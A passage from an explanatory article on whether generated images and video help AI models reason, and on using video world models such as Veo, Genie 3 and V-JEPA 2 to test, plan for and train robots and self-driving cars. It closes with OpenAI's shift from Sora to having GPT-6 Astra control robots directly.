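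The worst losses came on VSTAR, a test of finding small objects in detailed photographs. In one case, the generator replaced a small blue stool with a large white one, and the model based its answer on the white one. Yu and colleagues compared three conditions with the same hint. One model got 60.2 percent right with the hint alone, 58.6 percent when a second copy of the original photograph was added, and 49.7 percent when a generated picture was added instead. When the hint asked for a close-up, cropping the original led to 72.1 percent correct answers, against 51.2 percent for generating a close-up, on the same 43 questions.

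Only one task improved consistently. It asks whether an object would fit in a given place, and accuracy rose for 12 of the 13 pairs, by up to 23.8 points. A picture should help with this kind of question because the scene does not exist yet, but most of the gain may have come from writing the hint or considering the question a second time. One of the pairs gained 8.9 points over answering directly, but when Yu and colleagues compared the generated picture with the hint alone for the same two models, the difference was only 1.9 points, which could easily be chance.

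Better pictures would solve part of the problem. When the researchers supplied correct helper pictures, the same vision-language model gained 5.1 points on mazes and about 2 to 3 points on two other tasks. In *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026) found larger gains from drawing a coordinate grid over a puzzle. The vision-language model Qwen3.5-9B went from 25 to 90 percent on easy mazes, but only from 0 to 6 percent on hard ones.

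Most of the openly available unified models, which both read and generate images, scored close to zero even with the same correct grids. Their main weakness was understanding the pictures, so drawing better ones would not have helped much. Zhu and colleagues also found that some earlier tests had reported gains from drawing every step mostly because those tests revealed how many moves the best solution needed.

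There is better evidence for the reverse, that reasoning in text helps models generate images. *UReason* (2026) found that it improved the pictures of all eight unified models it tested. The pictures improved further when the models drew from only the final instruction their reasoning produced, without the reasoning itself. Prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol similarly improved pictures for difficult captions.

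These experiments concern pictures that a model makes while answering a question. They don't test the hope Ilya Sutskever expressed in 2021 that training on images would give a model better concepts, because a model could learn a lot from images in training without benefiting from drawing new ones later.

A model might also reason visually without producing a finished picture. *Oddin* (2026) starts from a unified model that draws intermediate pictures and trains it to replace each one with a few latent tokens. The training relies on the model's own drawings, and recent models can draw well enough for this on suitable tasks. Using these tokens would avoid rendering details that the problem does not need, but would make the steps harder for people to check than drawn ones, such as a red circle moving through a maze.

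## 2023 to 2026: Generated worlds for robots and cars

The most ambitious claim about generated worlds is that they are accurate enough to train, test or guide machines in the real world. This claim is also easier to check than most, because researchers can observe whether a robot completes its task.

### One task, three uses

Suppose a two-armed robot has to put a banana in a bowl. A program called a policy, usually a neural network, turns the instruction and the robot's camera images into movements. A generator that predicts what the cameras will show after each movement could help in three ways.

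Developers could use a generator to make training data. They usually train policies on recordings of people steering a robot by remote control, which are slow to collect. The generator could add examples with different bananas and kitchens, or let the policy practice by trial and error in generated scenes.

They could also use it to rate a policy before trying that policy on a robot. The policy receives generated pictures instead of real ones, and someone counts how often the banana ends up in the bowl.

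The robot could also use generated video to plan. It would try reaching for the banana from the left, from the right and from above in the video, then carry out the movement that worked best.

Different errors matter for each use. A generator in which bananas slip too often can still rank policies correctly if they slip equally often for every policy. Planning only requires that better movements lead to better generated results. Training is riskier because a policy can learn to exploit the generator's errors, as Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent did.

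Conventional simulators have the same problem. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube in 2019. OpenAI kept changing the friction, object weights and other conditions in a physics simulator so that the policy could not depend on any one set of conditions.

In 2023, researchers from several universities and Google DeepMind built UniSim, a system that generates video in response to actions, from instructions such as opening a drawer to exact movements of a robot arm. They trained policies entirely inside UniSim and then ran them on a real robot without further training. The skills carried over, though the tasks were simple, such as pushing blocks around a table. Two of the researchers, Yilun Du and Sherry Yang, later worked on a more thorough test of generated video at Google DeepMind.

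### Rating robot policies with Veo

For that test, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, started from Google's general video generator Veo 2. They trained it further on robot recordings, so that it takes a picture of a scene and a planned series of arm positions and generates what the robot's cameras would show. An episode works like this:

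1. Veo and the policy both receive the first frame from the robot's four cameras. For Veo, the four views form a single picture, which helps keep them consistent.
2. The policy plans about one second of movement.
3. Veo generates what the four cameras would show during that movement.
4. The policy plans its next movement from the new pictures, and the cycle continues until the episode reaches eight seconds.
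5. A person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

The team tested eight versions of Google's own robot policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and repeated the tests on real robots. Some instructions contained typos or were in another language. Together with later experiments, the study includes more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

To check whether Veo put the policies in the right order, the researchers used a score for ranking errors:

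ranking error = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, otherwise 0 )

Here n is the number of policies and R is a policy's success rate on the real robot. Suppose three policies succeed 60, 50 and 30 percent of the time on the real robot, and the simulator swaps the top two. Each of those two has an error of 0.10 and the third has none, so the score is about 0.07. Swapping a good policy with a bad one raises the score much more than swapping two nearly equal ones.

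Veo ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones but were too low. A developer could use this simulator to pick the best of several policies, but not to find out whether that policy is good enough for a customer's kitchen.

Choromanski and colleagues then tested unfamiliar scenes. They gave the image editor Nano Banana a written instruction, such as to add a pink kitchen brush to the table, and it edited the first frame. Another version of Veo generated the views from the other three cameras. The team then set up matching scenes with real objects.

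The simulator predicted that extra toys on the table would affect the best policy least, a colored cloth in the background more, and a new object to pick up most. This order largely held in real trials, with a ranking error of 0.06. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but with so few kinds of change, this could still be chance. The videos also helped explain the failures. In one, the policy was told to put the pink brush in the bowl but reached for the banana.

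These experiments put DALL-E's basic ability to practical use, since a few words are enough to create a new test for a robot. This is most useful for tests that would be dangerous to stage. In one generated scene, a robot told "Quick, grab the red block!" touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The team repeated such scenes with real props and saw the same behavior, but did not report how often the simulator raised false alarms or missed a real danger.

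Generated episodes lasted only eight seconds, and contact with small objects remained difficult. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

Choromanski and colleagues acknowledged that physics simulators may be better for tasks with a lot of contact. They objected mostly to the work simulators require. Someone has to model every laptop and pair of scissors, soft objects and people are hard to simulate, and matching the look of real camera images can take months.

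### An elephant in the road

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, makes a similar argument for simulating events that its cars almost never encounter. On February 6, 2026, it announced a world model built on Genie 3, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). By then, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, but they had probably encountered few, if any, tornadoes or elephants.

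Waymo (2026) contrasts its method with simulators that companies train only on their own recordings. Waymo started with Genie 3, which had already learned from a large and varied collection of videos, including some of elephants. It then trained the model to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Lidar measures distances with laser light, and Waymo's cars use it alongside cameras.

Engineers can change a scene by typing a request, moving the other cars and the traffic lights, or steering the simulated car differently. For example, they can ask whether a car that yielded in a recorded drive could have safely gone ahead. Systems that only reconstruct a recorded street in 3D fail when the new route strays too far from the original, because nobody recorded the view from there. A generator can invent the missing parts, but this is also a weakness for testing, since the invented parts may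 differ from the real street in important details, such as a hidden driveway.

Waymo published example videos but no measurements of how closely its simulations match real drives. A failure in a generated scene is useful because engineers can investigate it, as DeepMind's team did with the scissors. Passing a generated scene safely is much weaker evidence, because the elephant, for example, may have behaved more predictably than a real one. Waymo could test the simulator by starting it from the first seconds of recorded near misses that were not in its training data, then comparing the car's decisions in the simulation with its decisions on the full recordings.

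### Does better-looking video get more tasks done?

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, tested generated video for planning. An agent proposes several plans, a generator shows what each would look like, and the agent carries out the plan with the best predicted result. The agent then looks at its new surroundings and starts again. With M candidate plans, it chooses

m* = argmaxₘ S(Aₘ, Oₘ | o, g), for m = 1, …, M

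Aₘ is a plan, Oₘ is the video the generator predicts for that plan, o is what the agent currently sees, g is the goal and S is a score. In the banana example, S would be highest for the video in which the banana lands in the bowl.

They used four kinds of task, all in conventional simulators. In the recognition task, the agent has to identify an object that is partly hidden or visible only from an awkward angle, and it may move for a better view. In the navigation task, it has to find the spot shown in a given picture. The third task is to answer questions about a building after exploring it, and the fourth is to grasp and place objects with a robot arm. The table gives success rates in percent for three of them. In each row, the same vision-language model proposes the plans. "Retrained" means Zhang and colleagues trained the generator further on examples of actions and their visible results.

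| Generator used for planning | Recognition | Navigation | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 35.4 | 44.5 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 57.7 | 40.3 | 44.0 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, retrained | 61.0 | 43.1 | 46.5 |
| Wan 2.1 | 58.3 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| Wan 2.1, retrained | 62.6 | 45.1 | not reported |
| Runway Gen 4 | 64.8 | not reported | not reported |

Generated video clearly helped with recognition and navigation. Part of the gain could come from considering several plans, but that cannot explain why the retrained generators did better than the originals. Recognition also rose from 53.4 to 61.0 percent when the retrained Stable Video Diffusion generated about 11 predictions per episode instead of 3.

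The best generator raised the robot arm's success rate by only 2 percentage points. That is four more successes in 200 attempts (50 at each of four tasks), which could easily be chance. The question-answering score also rose only slightly, from 45.7 to at most 48.6. Showing how a room looks from two steps to the left is apparently much easier than showing what happens when a gripper closes on an object.

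Zhang and colleagues concluded that visual quality does not guarantee success and that control matters more. They use "control" to mean how closely the predicted pictures match what the agent sees after it acts. If the agent turns left and the generator shows an attractive view of the wrong room, the picture misleads the agent. In their best example, a retrained Stable Video Diffusion, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat the original Wan 2.1, with 14 billion, at both recognition and navigation.

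Runway Gen 4, a commercial model that takes text instructions, complicates this conclusion because it had the highest recognition score without any retraining. A good enough general generator may therefore make up for a lack of special training, at least for this task. Runway does not publish the model's size or training data, so the reason for its success is unknown.

Later work mostly supports Zhang and colleagues. *WorldArena* (2026) found that the commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best visual scores but showed limited improvement on robot-specific measures. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) gives a reason why plausible video is not enough. When an agent acts on one prediction after another, small errors can accumulate until control breaks down, a problem GameNGen's developers also faced. Another survey, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), treats the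 World-in-World results as a challenge to the assumption that a higher video-quality score means a better simulator.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for many years, has long argued that models should predict an abstract description of the future that leaves out irrelevant and unpredictable details, rather than predicting pixels. To put a banana in a bowl, a robot needs to predict where the banana and the gripper will be. A video generator also has to produce the grain of the table, the reflections on the bowl and the exact movement of a curtain in the background. Most of this is irrelevant to the task, and the curtain's movement is also impossible to predict.

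*V-JEPA 2* (2025), which LeCun co-wrote, puts the idea into practice. The program hides part of a video, and the network predicts a description of the hidden part instead of its pixels. In simplified form, training minimizes

L = | P(E(visible part)) − E′(hidden part) |

E is an encoder that turns video into lists of numbers, P is the predictor, and E′ is a copy of the encoder that changes only slowly. The slow copy is meant to prevent a failure that could occur if training adjusted both encoders freely: they could give every video the same description, which would make every prediction accurate but useless.

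The network trained on more than a million hours of internet video. According to *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (2026), it then recognized the right action in 77.3 percent of clips on Something-Something v2, a test in which the movement matters more than the objects. For robots, the researchers trained a second version that also takes a robot arm's movements into account. This step needed only 62 hours of unlabeled robot recordings.

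To plan, the robot compares the predicted description after each possible movement with the description of a goal picture, and picks the movement that brings them closest:

a* = argminₐ | P(E(current picture), a) − E(goal picture) |

This worked on real robot arms, for tasks that involve grasping objects, in places where the researchers had collected no training data. However, people had to supply the subgoals. For the banana, these might be pictures of the gripper around it, the banana above the bowl and the banana in the bowl. Working out those steps is a large part of the problem in a new kitchen.

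There is a good case for generating pictures when testing robots. The policies in the Veo study take camera pictures as input, so a simulator for them has to produce pictures. A person checking for dangerous behavior also needs to see details such as the scissors on the laptop.

An abstract description can also leave out details that the task needs, as Ha and Schmidhuber's encoder did in the racing game. *V-JEPA 2* acknowledges that its robot version depends on what the encoder captures. Veo generates compressed latents too, so the two approaches are closer than the slogan about pixels suggests. The main difference is that Veo's latents have to keep enough detail to reconstruct a convincing picture.

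LeCun's case is stronger for planning. World-in-World found that image quality was not what mattered most for planners, which fits his view, but its results do not include V-JEPA 2. A fair test would give both kinds of model the same robot data and tasks.

### OpenAI moves from video to robots

On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video generator. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives April 26 as the closing date for the app and website, and September 24 for developers' access. It reports that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day. The number of daily users had peaked at around a million and then fallen by more than half. Sora's team had proposed a new model to generate video inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI decided that training it would cost too much.

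When OpenAI dropped generated video as a product, a spokesperson told Axios that the research team would continue to work on "world simulation research to advance robotics" (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*). The company therefore kept the hope it had expressed in 2024 that video models would become simulators.

On May 31, Sam Altman announced that a team called OpenAI Robotics was hiring. According to 宋, Altman wrote that the team had grown out of world simulation research led by Aditya Ramesh. Ramesh had also led the DALL-E project.

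OpenAI broke up its separate robotics team before the end of the year. On November 13, Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reported for Fortune that the team's researchers had moved to the main research group under Mark Chen, and its hardware and applied robotics staff to the organization Greg Brockman leads. A spokesperson confirmed the changes but said they were meant to speed up work on robots, not scale it back. OpenAI still plans to show a humanoid robot in 2027.

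Explaining the reorganization to Shao, OpenAI said its researchers had assumed at the start of the year that the best way to make progress on robots was to build on models such as Sora. It said its general models, including GPT-6 Astra, then turned out to be able to control robots directly. According to 宋, OpenAI originally planned for a video model to learn physical intuition, which it would then transfer to a robot policy, but it skipped the video model step.

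This is evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but weaker evidence that the original plan would have failed. The company reportedly lost $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter and was trying to concentrate on fewer products. It could have changed plans just because a cheaper approach works moderately well.

### A general model takes over the robot arm

On October 14, 2026, Nvidia researchers published Astranomy, the best-known test of GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller. They used RoboLab-120, which has 120 tasks in a detailed simulator. The tasks require a robot to recognize objects, understand how they relate to one another and follow procedures. Astra received no additional training for robots.

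虎嗅网's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) describes three ways of using Astra. The model could generate the robot's movements directly. It could also work as an agent inside Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, which preserved the history of the task and gave it access to other tools. Or it could supervise a specialized policy. The agent succeeded 74.8 percent of the time and direct control 66.3 percent, compared with 51.0 percent for Lakeside, a specialized policy that 宋 takes from the benchmark's leaderboard for comparison. The agent did about as well with vague instructions, which would be useful in a home.

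Success rates on the same tasks vary with the set-up. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports a separate run with a success rate of 57.1 percent on a standard budget and 69.2 percent on ten times that budget. Both rates are far above the 28.0 percent of π0.5, the best of the listed vision-language-action models. These models are policies that companies make by training a vision-language model on robot movements.

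Astra beats the specialists but is still unreliable. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) ranked it ahead of all 40 public policies on RoboDojo, another set of simulated tasks, with an average success rate of only 22.5 percent. That was still much higher than the 0.9 percent average of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. On tasks that require precision, Astra succeeded 4.0 percent of the time, half as often as a specialized policy that ranked seventh overall.

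Astra also handled simple movements better than precise ones in trials on a real robot arm. It put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in 2 of 20, according to 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

Astra is also slow. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that it has to stop for seconds at a time to compute its next movement, and that it is far too large to run on board a robot. These pauses are a problem when a robot handles moving objects, though not in a simulator that can be paused while the model runs.

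In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot measured how much text and image data Astra used. When Astra controlled the robot directly, 50 RoboDojo tasks took 1.13 billion tokens, or about 23 million per task. Letting π0.5 handle part of the movement reduced the total to 625 million, and the combination succeeded 48 percent of the time on the tasks Galbot chose.

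Another Nvidia system, ASPIRE, avoids some of these delays by having the model write code for the robot. It records what the cameras recognized, where the gripper tried to grasp and what it bumped into, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026). If the robot drops a cup, the model searches the record for the cause, rewrites the program and tries again. Programs that work go into a library for later tasks. With Astra, ASPIRE succeeded on 99 percent of the 80 tasks in LIBERO-Pro, another simulated test. Because ASPIRE could practice and correct its programs repeatedly, this result isn't comparable with a policy's success on a first attempt.

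### Do robots still need generated worlds?

Astra's results weaken the case for generated video most clearly in planning. Astra can often choose a useful movement without generating a video of the outcome, which is why OpenAI could skip the Sora step. But Astra and the video generators both fail at precise contact. The results do not show that visual training is unnecessary, because Astra relies on camera images and none of these tests separate what it learned from images from what it learned from text.

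Robots will still need training data as long as they need small, fast policies of their own, but generated video now competes with simulations built by Astra as a source of that data. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to build simulated environments. In one demonstration described by 虎嗅网, a researcher gave Astra recordings of a real robot from several angles, and it rebuilt the scene in a physics simulator and estimated its physical properties. If this works routinely, it removes much of the work that Choromanski and colleagues gave as a reason to prefer generated video.

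Astra is least likely to replace generated worlds in testing. A robot that runs on a general model needs testing as much as any other, and Nvidia ran its own comparison in a simulator. It is not yet clear whether generated video or physics simulators will be better for testing, and the answer may be different for a person's hand on a table than for a puzzle piece in a slot.

Roboticists disagree about whether general models will replace specialized ones. According to an investor's account in 虎嗅网, about a third of attendees at a major robotics conference in late September thought language models would eventually solve everything. The largest group expected general and specialized models to divide the work, and the rest thought general models would never really solve physical tasks. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) tests one way to divide the work, letting Astra hand control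 for a limited time to a world action model, a policy that also learns to predict how a scene will change.

Nvidia is also still developing world models. Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise* that the company presented new world action models at a robotics conference in November, alongside tools that let general models write robot code. *GRAIL*, one of Nvidia's papers, uses generated worlds to make 3D objects and scenes for a conventional simulator. The generator can then supply variety while the simulator's physics engine calculates what happens when the robot touches something.
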